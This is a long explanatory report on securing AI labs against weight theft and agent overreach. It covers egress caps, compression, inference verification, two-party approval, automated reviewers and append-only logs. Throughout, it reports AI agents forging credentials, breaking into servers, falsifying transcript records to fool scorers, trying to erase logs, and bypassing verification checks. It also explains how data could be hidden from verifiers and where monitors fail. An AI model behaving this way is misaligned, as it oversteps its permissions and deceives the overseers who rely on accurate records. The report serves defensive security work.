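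Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft finishes before people can intervene, for example when 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives a security team time to find and stop it. A slow theft takes months or years, by which time newer models may have made the stolen one worthless. In Rinberg's view, a cap is meant to turn a fast theft into an intermediate one. Monitoring then forces the thief to work even more slowly to avoid being caught.

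That second step needs monitoring wherever the weights are, and Anthropic's monitoring has had gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and automated monitoring covered none of them. People found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. An agent slowly copying the weights would not have needed to delete anything, so it might have gone unnoticed.

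### Compressing the text to lower the cap

If the company can send the same answers in fewer bytes, it can lower the cap without affecting customers. Greenblatt proposed an inner data center that holds the valuable model and an outer one that deals with customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model that the company could tolerate losing. The outer center passes each question to the inner one, where the valuable model writes an answer. The inner center compresses the answer using the weaker model's predictions, and only the compressed version counts against the cap. The outer center then reconstructs the answer with its own copy of the weaker model and sends it to the customer.

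The method is called arithmetic coding, and it uses fewer bits for tokens to which the weaker model assigns a higher probability. A token with a probability of 90% takes about 0.15 bits, while one with a probability of 1% takes 6.6 bits. The company can reduce outgoing data further by not sending back the question, which the outer center already has, or the rejected drafts when the strong model writes several answers and picks one. Researchers who use the model heavily could work from machines next to the inner center, with a separate limit on what leaves those machines.

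In an experiment with small models for Greenblatt's article, Fabien Roger compressed the output to less than one bit per token. Reaching a tenth of a bit seemed unlikely without further steps, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested compression on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Using predictions from Mistral-7B, an ordinary open model, they compressed the text to 0.18 of its original size. They then trained small add-ons to the model, called adapters, for ten topics such as coding and creative writing. The right adapter reduced the ratio to 0.09. When a program chose the adapter from the question alone, the ratio was 0.10.

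At a compression ratio of 0.10, a terabyte of daily text becomes 100 GB, which is the cap in the first row of the table. If an uncompressed token takes two bytes, the best ratio is about 1.4 bits per token, still 14 times the figure Greenblatt hoped for. The method is also fragile because both data centers must compute exactly the same predictions, and a tiny numerical difference between their machines can ruin the rest of an answer.

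More compression is possible if the customer doesn't need the exact wording. When the researchers asked a model to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, the ratio fell from 0.073 to 0.039.

Their most extreme method works like the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The larger Claude Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The inner center can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions, so only the ten bits of answers have to leave it. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not solve alone, this method solved 23% to 72% on standard benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The ten bits were 0.06% to 0.4% of the size of a full answer.

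These results probably overstate how well the method works. Opus had the correct solution when it answered the questions, which it would not have with a real customer. Much of the improvement also came from Haiku checking its own work. On school mathematics problems, Haiku recovered 19% when it answered its own questions and 23% when Opus answered them. Rinberg and colleagues suggest ordinary compression as a fallback when the questions fail, but the cap must then be high enough for all the answers that need compression.

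### Checking that answers match the model

The share in the formula can also come down. A thief who hides weights in customers' answers has to make the model choose different words than it otherwise would. The 2025 paper by Rinberg and colleagues describes a way to detect this.

A model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The company logs every question and answer with the seed and the exact model version. A separate verification server checks a random sample of the logged answers against a trusted copy of the model. If the answers came from that model and seed, nearly every token should match. The security team investigates large discrepancies.

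Some legitimate tokens fail to match because chips' rounding varies slightly with the order in which they add numbers. In the experiments, such rounding could have changed the choice for about 2% of tokens. The verifier therefore scores how plausible each token is, given the seed, and accepts those that rounding could explain.

A thief can still hide data within that tolerance. At a position where the verifier would accept only one token, the thief can send nothing, but if it would accept two, the choice between them carries one bit. If two tokens are acceptable at 2% of positions and only one is acceptable elsewhere, the thief can send an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with almost 17 for a free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

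Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with answers to 500 real prompts. On the largest, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the information in the text. For a 1 TB model and about 1 TB of traffic a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. The check takes relatively little compute, since a model can score a finished answer in a single pass instead of generating it again token by token. The company can also check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

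False alarms could make the system harder to run than these numbers suggest. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, so the number of legitimate results someone might have to check could differ by a factor of up to 100. A security team would also need a rule for when suspicious tokens, taken together, should trigger an alarm. The best rule depends on whether the thief spreads the data over many accounts or concentrates it in a few.

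The bound also holds only if the log is complete and nobody can alter it, and if the thief cannot control the verification server, predict which answers it will check, or choose the seeds. A thief who had taken over the log could record innocent answers and send different ones. Verification is therefore vulnerable to a common-cause failure if the log or the server shares credentials with the machines being checked.

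The benefits of compression and verification do not multiply. Suppose a model writes 1 TB of text a day and verification limits a thief to 0.5% of that, or 5 GB. Compressing the text tenfold lets the company lower the cap to 100 GB, but the thief can still hide the same 5 GB in the choice of words. Stealing 1 TB of uncompressed weights would take 200 days either way. The lower cap helps if verification fails, because the thief could then take at most 100 GB a day instead of 1 TB and would need ten days instead of one.

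Verification catches a tampered server, but it doesn't protect the weights if the model itself outputs them as part of its normal behavior. This gap matters particularly for agents. If an agent reads part of a weights file and repeats it in its answer, the trusted copy would produce the same answer from the same input, so verification would detect nothing wrong and only the cap would slow the leak.

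### What gets past a cap

Other things besides passwords are small enough to get past a cap. A limit of 100 GB a day allows about 1.2 MB a second. The private 731-megabyte CyberGym file that OpenAI's agents copied in July would take ten and a half minutes to send at the full rate, or an hour and three quarters at a tenth of it. A company's source code would not take much longer, and an important research idea might fit in a paragraph. Even some weights are small enough, since an adapter that specializes a public model for a private purpose may be only 10 to 200 MB.

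An attacker may not need to steal the weights. Greenblatt noted that someone who had hacked a data center could run the model there without supervision, which is probably less harmful than stealing it but still dangerous. In a milder incident in April 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a software flaw to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had accessed the weights. A cap would have made no difference, because the contractors only needed the model's answers.

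Competitors can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign of over 13 million exchanges that the company attributed to the AI developer MiniMax. At 2 KB per answer, those exchanges would total only 26 GB, and a cap would treat them the same as answers to ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

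Somebody could also carry the weights out of the building on a storage device. To make this harder, Greenblatt suggested a data center with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and staff work in groups that watch one another. An agent might persuade or pay someone to carry out a drive.

The cap also slows the company's own transfers, which is a more everyday problem. The company may train a model in one data center and run it in several others. Anthropic, for example, offers its models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, a 1,000 GB model would take ten days to reach each new site, so in practice the company needs either exceptions for approved transfers or a secure way to move the weights physically.

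An exception to the cap could be the fastest way to steal the weights. An agent with permission to start a transfer might only have to change the destination, without hiding anything in customers' text. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls among its next steps, but gave no number for egress. The need for transfers will probably grow as the company adds computing sites at more providers, some with weaker security than others. How well a cap protects the weights then depends heavily on who can approve an exception and whether an agent could get that approval by itself.

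## Approval by two parties before code or models are deployed

Under two-party authorization, an agent cannot approve its own request for an exception to an egress cap. Large technology companies adopted this rule to guard against employees who are dishonest or whose accounts have been hacked.

### Google's check on production code

Google runs Search, Maps and YouTube on a cluster management system called Borg. Google (2019) describes Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), a check on which programs may start there. BAB is meant to stop an employee, or anyone using an employee's stolen credentials, from accessing user data alone.

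According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (BAB), most code changes need approval from at least one engineer other than the author. An isolated build system then turns the source code into a program and signs a certificate listing the sources and a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. When someone asks to run the program, Borg's central controller uses BAB to check it against the policy for its service. If it passes, the controller issues the cryptographic credential the program needs to reach other services. Otherwise the job does not start, even if the submitter has permission to launch jobs. The policy is also code, so loosening it requires a review too.

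BAB was still central to Google's security in November 2025, when *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reported that the company launched more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week, or over 6,000 a second. People can keep up because they review a code change once, and software checks the signatures at every launch.

An AI laboratory would get less protection from the same design. Google says that human review before deployment is poorly suited to the iterative development of machine learning code, so it uses other controls for that code, which it does not describe. Agents in AI laboratories routinely write this kind of code. BAB also does little once a job is running. It rechecks jobs at least once a day and notifies the service's owners if one no longer complies, but it leaves the response to them.

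### Anthropic's control on access to weights

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed a similar rule for every system used to develop, train, host and deploy leading models. Nobody would have standing access to critical production systems. Employees would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a narrower control that covered access to model weights. An employee authenticates with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic also introduced cryptographic signing for changes to code repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure. Some of these changes get extra reviews, and Claude helps review routine ones.

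That description is about employees, and it doesn't cover what happens when an agent acts with an employee's permission, or whether a change that Claude both wrote and reviewed counts as approved by two parties. Neither company's account includes the number of requests that approvers refuse, so outsiders can judge the design but not how carefully people use it.

### One request from proposal to expiry

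Suppose an agent wants to copy a new model's weights to a second data center for testing. A system that combined the two companies' designs could handle the request like this:

1. The agent submits a proposal that identifies the file by its hash and gives the destination, the reason and the time needed.
2. An engineer reads the proposal and signs it with a physical key. The signature covers every field, so it becomes invalid if anyone changes the destination.
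3. A gateway that neither the agent nor the engineer administers checks the signature and confirms that the two identities differ. It then issues a credential that works for this transfer only, for two hours.
4. When the transfer starts, the gateway compares the actual file and destination with the signed proposal and blocks any mismatch.
5. After two hours the credential stops working, whether or not anyone remembers to withdraw it.

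The fourth step prevents an agent from getting approval for one action and carrying out another. The procedure depends on keeping the gateway's keys secure, because an agent that stole them could sign its own permissions, much as agents forged administrator credentials at OpenAI in July. Expiry keeps old permissions from accumulating, but it cannot undo a transfer that finished within the two hours.

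### Emergency overrides

When a service is down and the repair cannot wait for a reviewer, Google's engineers can set an emergency flag that lets unreviewed code run. They can also use the flag if BAB fails and blocks every deployment, including the one that would repair it. The engineer must give a justification, which BAB logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. BAB also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a similar "breakglass" feature for customers, which marks the deployment in the audit log.

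An override lets a change be deployed without the second approval, so somebody has to review it afterwards. Otherwise the unreviewed code may keep running after the emergency, and engineers may start using the override whenever a reviewer is slow. Even a prompt review comes too late if the emergency action sent weights to an outside server. A laboratory could reasonably allow overrides for restarting a service but not for releasing weights.

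Agents make overrides riskier because they may treat a failed check as an obstacle to work around. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from Anthropic's incident log, in which a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with a flag that skipped verification. Requiring a person's physical key for the override would discourage this, but requiring a written justification would not, because an agent can produce a plausible one in seconds.

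### How carefully people review agents' requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure proves little by itself, since most of the commands are probably safe. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers take part in a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving one request after another.

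The testers had no codebase of their own at risk, so engineers guarding a real cluster might do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. But the gap is very large, and people in other studies also approved things they should have refused.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review 12 agent requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, but 24.2% with a display that connected the request to the agent's earlier steps and stated the combined effect. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The study could not establish that organizing the information this way helped more than listing it in a plain chronological log.

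These volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, even with the conventional prompt. The tasks differed, but a likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were unsafe, while the testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. A laboratory's reviewers are in a situation more like the testers'.

Setting rules in advance does not necessarily help people block an agent's overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who first wrote standing rules blocked these 7 actions at a rate 20 percentage points lower than people who reviewed every action separately. The rule writers had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then mostly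 said yes when asked.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a short command that ran a script but not the script's contents. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing agents' logs and changes because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

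### Agents as approvers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by giving most approvals to another model. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about those cases. In the first version, the two passes together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

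A blocked agent can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed within three attempts about 43% of the time. Real attempts are probably similar to one another, which would lower that figure. The risk from repeated attempts explains why Anthropic stops the agent and turns to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Results in later tests varied widely with the cases used. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Inside Anthropic, the reviewer stopped an agent that was trying to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

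In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the April version on tasks that left the permitted scope or risk unclear. It missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. One reason was that 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which the system allowed automatically without sending them to the reviewer. Agents could use these edits to get the same effect as a command that would have needed approval. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did see. The tasks were deliberately harder than everyday work, but an agent cleaning up a shared cluster could easily receive equally vague instructions.

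OpenAI's version reviews only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks that planted malicious instructions in what the agent read. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make its request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox.

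Adding a human check after the automated reviewer may catch few additional dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only 6 of those. Together they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the reviewer missed were apparently hard for people to catch too.

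Checking whether code is correct, the main purpose of review before deployment, seems even harder for models than spotting a dangerous command. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models each review 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Overall, the models were right 53% of the time. Replacing BAB's second engineer with one of them would therefore remove most of the scrutiny, even though each change would still have a second signature.

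### Why two copies of one model are not two parties

Giving two copies of a model separate credentials helps if someone steals one set, but the copies do not judge requests independently. They have the same weights, so a misleading request that convinces one will often convince the other. If the copy requesting a deployment has a hidden goal, the copy approving it may have the same goal.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how often three copies of one model were all wrong together when judging a teammate's state of mind in the cooperative card game Hanabi. For Claude models, this happened 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as it would have if their errors were independent. The beta-factor model describes the same effect in pumps and valves.

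Using a different model as the approver helps, but some cases are hard for all models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that Claude had generated. Two reviews by fresh Claude sessions found 64 of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 and missed the other 65. The study is small, and some of the gain may reflect GPT-5.4's strength as a reviewer, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even stronger limit, with a panel of nine model judges providing about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

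Narrow checks restore more independence because they don't rely on a model's judgment. A program can compare a hash or look up whether a destination is public, and the result will be the same however persuasive the agent is. Test results are similarly independent. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that hidden tests had failed and let them attempt one repair, the share of 20-step projects that ended correctly rose from 51% to 59%. The agents had been unable to find many of those errors by themselves.

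People may also do better when they approve fewer and larger things. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, so the figures show that people pay attention to plans but not that they would notice a dangerous one. The 17% catch rate early in Anthropic's sessions suggests that making approvals rare isn't enough. Approvers also need to see the consequences, and laboratories could keep them alert by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request and recording who approves it.

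### Which actions need approval, and what waiting costs

Approval is most valuable when a single action could cause an irreparable loss or disable the safeguards against one. Fairly few actions in a laboratory could do either.

| Action | Why a mistake is serious | What software can check first |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing or moving weights | Nobody can recall an outside copy | The file and destination match the signed request |
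| Changing or disabling logs | Later harm may leave no evidence | A separate log keeps recording during the change |
| Deleting backups | The last clean copy may disappear | Another verified copy exists elsewhere |
| Widening network access | Many agents may gain a way out | The destination is on an approved list and access expires |
| Changing the approval rules | Every other action on the list loses its protection | The author and the approver are different people |

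A list of actions can miss harm that an agent assembles from permitted steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. It copies raw invoice rows into a report and then asks to send the report. The request looks fine because the recipient and the tool are both permitted. An agent could similarly move weights by first copying them into an ordinary-looking archive. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files each new file came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

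The time people spend on approvals depends almost entirely on how many requests reach them. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the one that stated consequences. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 agent actions an hour, in the same proportions as in OpenAI's snapshot. Reviewing all 720 requests to leave the sandbox, at 33 seconds each, would take nearly seven people working without a break. Reviewing only the three cases in which the agent stopped to ask would take less than two minutes an hour. At 1.3 million actions an hour, the rate Anthropic reached in August, reviewing every request would take about 860 people, and reviewing only the cases in which the agent stopped to ask would take about four.

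Waiting for an approval can use up more resources than the review itself. If a job that has reserved 1,000 chips sits idle for 15 minutes, the laboratory loses 250 chip-hours, and a request made at night may wait until morning. Agents can avoid much of this delay by requesting approval before the job is ready to run. Laboratories can also exempt actions that reduce risk, such as revoking a credential or closing a network route. These actions are usually easy to reverse, and waiting for a second approval would give a harmful process more time to finish.

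## Logs that cannot be altered: Certificate Transparency and agents' transcripts

A record of who approved what is useful only if nobody can rewrite it. The best-tested protection comes from the web, where organizations have run public append-only logs of website certificates for over a decade.

A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Browsers accept certificates from many organizations, called certificate authorities. In 2011 hackers broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says this breach led to Certificate Transparency, a system in which certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never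 requested. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from at least two logs. A dishonest authority can still issue a false certificate, but it is hard to use one on the web without leaving a public record.

### How a reader checks a log

Readers of these logs don't have to trust whoever runs them, because they can check the log with hashes, or fingerprints, of its entries.

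The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 3, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 4. Repairing entry 4 breaks the match with entry 5, and so on to the end. Anyone who kept the latest hash can therefore detect the change. But checking is slow, because confirming that entry 3 belongs to a chain of a million entries requires recomputing nearly all the hashes.

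A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. Cox (2019), in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, explains how it works. For a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, and hashes those in pairs to get two. It hashes the last two together to get a single hash, called the root, which the operator signs and publishes.

Suppose a reader has entry 6 and the signed root, and wants proof that the entry is in the log. The operator supplies three hashes: one for entry 5, one for entries 7–8 and one for entries 1–4. The reader then does the following:

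1. Hash entry 6.
2. Combine the result with the hash of entry 5 to get the hash for entries 5–6.
3. Combine that with the hash for entries 7–8 to get the hash for entries 5–8.
4. Combine that with the hash for entries 1–4 to get the root.

If the result matches the signed root, entry 6 is in the log. To fake a match, the operator would need different data with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find any for the hash functions now in use. The hashes supplied for this check are called an inclusion proof. Their number is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, so each doubling of the log adds one hash. A proof for a million entries needs about 20 hashes. For the billion agent decisions that Anthropic's monitoring analyzed in August, it would need about 30, which take up less than a kilobyte.

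A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the reader saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies the hashes for entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The reader combines the first two to get the old root, then uses all three to get the new one. Because the same hashes produce both roots, the first six entries must be unchanged. If someone had altered entry 3, the hash for entries 1–4 would be different, and at least one of the two calculations would produce the wrong root.

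Both proofs protect an entry only once somebody else holds a root that covers it. The original Certificate Transparency logs issued a receipt immediately and then had a set period, usually 24 hours, to add the certificate. Under the standard, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013), anyone with a receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and a log that cannot supply one is not working correctly. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) describes a newer design at Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, in which the log adds the certificate before it returns the receipt.

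The newer design suits an AI laboratory better, since many harmful actions take far less than 24 hours. Under the older design, an agent that took over the log server could remove its own entries before any root included them. A gateway could prevent this by refusing to run a high-risk action until the log returns a receipt, but then no high-risk action could run while the log was down.

### How certificate logs have failed

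In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer, who runs the log-monitoring service Cert Spotter, counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. A security compromise was the root cause of only one. Six, and probably ten, happened because a log issued receipts for certificates before adding them. Some of these logs then missed the deadline for adding the certificates, and others lost certificates. Another six failures came from storing the log in an ordinary database, which can become corrupted and is slow to recover.

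One of the fatal failures occurred in a log called Yeti 2022. On June 30, 2021, Cert Spotter calculated a root from the log's first 65,569,149 entries, and the result did not match the published root. Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) traces the mismatch to one flipped bit in the hash of one entry, probably from a hardware error or a cosmic ray. Google's monitoring also found the problem, according to O'Brien's *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (2021).

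DigiCert, which ran the log, could not repair it because it had already signed a root computed from the wrong hash. It would have had to find a certificate that produced that hash, which is as hard as forging an entry. Browsers stopped relying on Yeti 2022, but web users noticed nothing because websites' certificates also had receipts from other logs.

Outsiders caught a one-bit error among 65 million entries, which is encouraging evidence about detection. But an accidental error breaks a log's proofs just as tampering would, so a faulty memory chip could leave a laboratory with only one log unable to prove anything. A laboratory should therefore write to at least two logs on separate systems.

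### Write-once storage, separate credentials and outside witnesses

Hashes reveal a change but cannot restore the original. If an intruder wipes the log server, readers still have the root but none of the entries. Write-once storage reduces this risk by preventing anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting files until a date fixed in advance. It suits logs because, as Ayer points out, a log never needs to update or delete anything. Operators can keep the entries in numbered files that never change.

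Write-once storage also preserves mistakes. In July one of OpenAI's agents saw a private key in some logs and asked the other agents for urgent containment. If a key ends up in write-once storage, nobody can remove it, so the laboratory has to replace the key on every system that accepts it.

The log also needs its own administrators, keys and servers, and the machines that run agents should only be able to add entries to it. In May 2020, DigiCert (2020) announced that weaknesses in Salt, a tool for managing servers, might have exposed the key that signed one log's receipts. The company shut that log down. Its three other logs were unaffected because it ran them separately.

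That separation was missing in OpenAI's July incident. The main record of what the agents wrote to one another was the message board itself, which was on a repository they had broken into. By the time OpenAI copied the board for investigators on July 20, agents had administrator rights on the cluster that ran it. METR found attempts by agents to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. It thinks significant alteration is unlikely but cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had saved an hourly hash of the messages somewhere the agents could not reach, investigators could have checked most of them for changes.

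Separate credentials protect a log from agents and intruders, but not from its own operator. An operator who controls both the system and its log can keep two versions of the log. Suppose engineers see an eight-entry log in which entry 3 records a disabled monitor, while an outside auditor sees one of the same length in which entry 3 is harmless. Each version has its own signed root, and all its inclusion and consistency proofs verify, so neither reader can discover the deception alone.

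Cox notes that such an operator has to maintain the lie forever, because each reader expects every later root to extend the earlier ones. The operator's signatures on the two readers' roots prove the deception, but only if someone compares the roots, which is the job of a witness. Transparency.dev describes witnesses as parties that verify that logs only grow and work together so that all readers see the same history. Before signing a new root, a witness requires a consistency proof showing that it extends the last root the witness signed.

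Suppose a log has three witnesses and readers accept a root only if two of them have signed it. Two conflicting roots of the same size would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. The protection depends on the witnesses being independent of the operator and of one another. Encrypted messengers have a similar problem with their logs of users' keys. Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026), in *Signal and Ready to MINGLE*, observe that current services rely on a few outside auditors for detection, which concentrates trust in them.

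A witness needs only hashes, so a laboratory could use one without revealing its transcripts. A witness would have helped METR, which could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it from the company's systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign that they weren't. With roots from an outside witness, METR could have checked that the files matched what OpenAI had logged in July.

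### What METR and OpenAI found in the transcripts

A transcript records an agent's reasoning, the commands it ran and the results it got back. METR, working with Redwood Research, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found at least 96, or just over 7%, in which the agent had falsified the record of a command or a result. All the cases were small, obvious tests. In one, the transcript showed SPOOFTEST as the output of a command that should have printed REAL.

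The agents did this because they believed the test's scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had not set it up to do that. They also tried to erase evidence already in the record, often by editing log files they could reach, but the transcripts did not come from those files.

More reassuringly, OpenAI's technical report states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate these records affected the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors "ultimately see". The table compares the two accounts.

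| | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Records covered | About 1,300 transcripts supplied by OpenAI | Logs that reach graders and monitors |
| Attempts covered | Those METR found from July 7 to 13 | Those OpenAI observed, with no dates given |
| False when written | At least 96 transcripts, all in small tests | No effect on those logs |
| Changed afterwards | No successful case found, but not ruled out | No effect on those logs |

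The two accounts agree about later changes but are harder to reconcile on entries that were false when written. OpenAI may keep another record, out of the agents' reach, that its graders and monitors use. Or the sentence may be true because nothing was reading the falsified parts. No scorer read the transcripts, and OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations. METR guesses that a scoring model, if OpenAI had used one, would have read transcripts like those METR received, in which case it would have received the false results.

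OpenAI has not published enough detail to show which explanation is right, so its sentence is weak evidence that a monitor would have seen what the agents did.

METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher than its count, because the software it used to search for falsified results missed some cases. Some falsification might also have been careful enough to leave no trace. METR considers this unlikely because it would expect to see some attempts between the crude tests and a perfect forgery, and it found none. But its review stopped at July 13, and agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure over the following six days.

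Surprisingly, the agents also did not seem to try to falsify their written reasoning, and the transcripts show them preparing the false results. A monitor that read everything would have had a good chance of noticing that an agent was about to make its record unreliable, even if it could not tell what happened next.

### Entries that were false from the start

An append-only log would not have prevented any of the 96 falsifications. If OpenAI had put every transcript into a Merkle tree as the agents worked, the tree would have contained the word SPOOFTEST, and readers could have obtained a valid proof that it was there. The proof would have shown that nobody changed the entry after it was written, but not that the entry was true.

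Certificate Transparency logs have also kept invalid entries intact, without any dishonesty. Hurst (2016) reported in *November 2015 Google 'pilot' and 'aviator' logged 3 certs with invalid signatures* that in November 2015 a software bug caused two of Google's logs to accept three certificates with invalid signatures.

A log can also be incomplete. Most of the transcripts METR received were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' containers sometimes reset and wiped the recent record. To estimate how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

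METR's method suggests a general remedy in which separate systems record the same action and the records are then compared. If an agent requests a file, the storage service can log the request and the gateway can log the transfer. An agent that falsifies its own transcript would then also have to falsify two other records, on machines it may not be able to reach. If all three records pass through one server, a single break-in could defeat the comparison.

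Records held by another company are even more independent. On July 20, OpenAI had credentials that its agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had its own evidence from the break-in, which included the hostname of OpenAI's repository and the same outside account. Even if OpenAI's agents had falsified every transcript at OpenAI, that hostname would have remained in Hugging Face's evidence.

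### What a log contributes to recovery

After a failure, engineers have to decide which machines to rebuild, which credentials to replace and which backups to trust. OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. A company with a sound log can identify those servers, so it doesn't have to rebuild every server the intruder might have reached. If the intruder stole a signing key, the log entry for the theft shows when it happened, and the company must distrust anything signed with the key from then on.

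A complete log is also evidence of what did not happen. In July, agents replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's repository with one they controlled, so that a later job might run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run it. If the download records were complete and the agents could not have edited them, this lack of evidence shows that no other job did. If the agents could have edited the records, it is safer to check every job that might have used the image.

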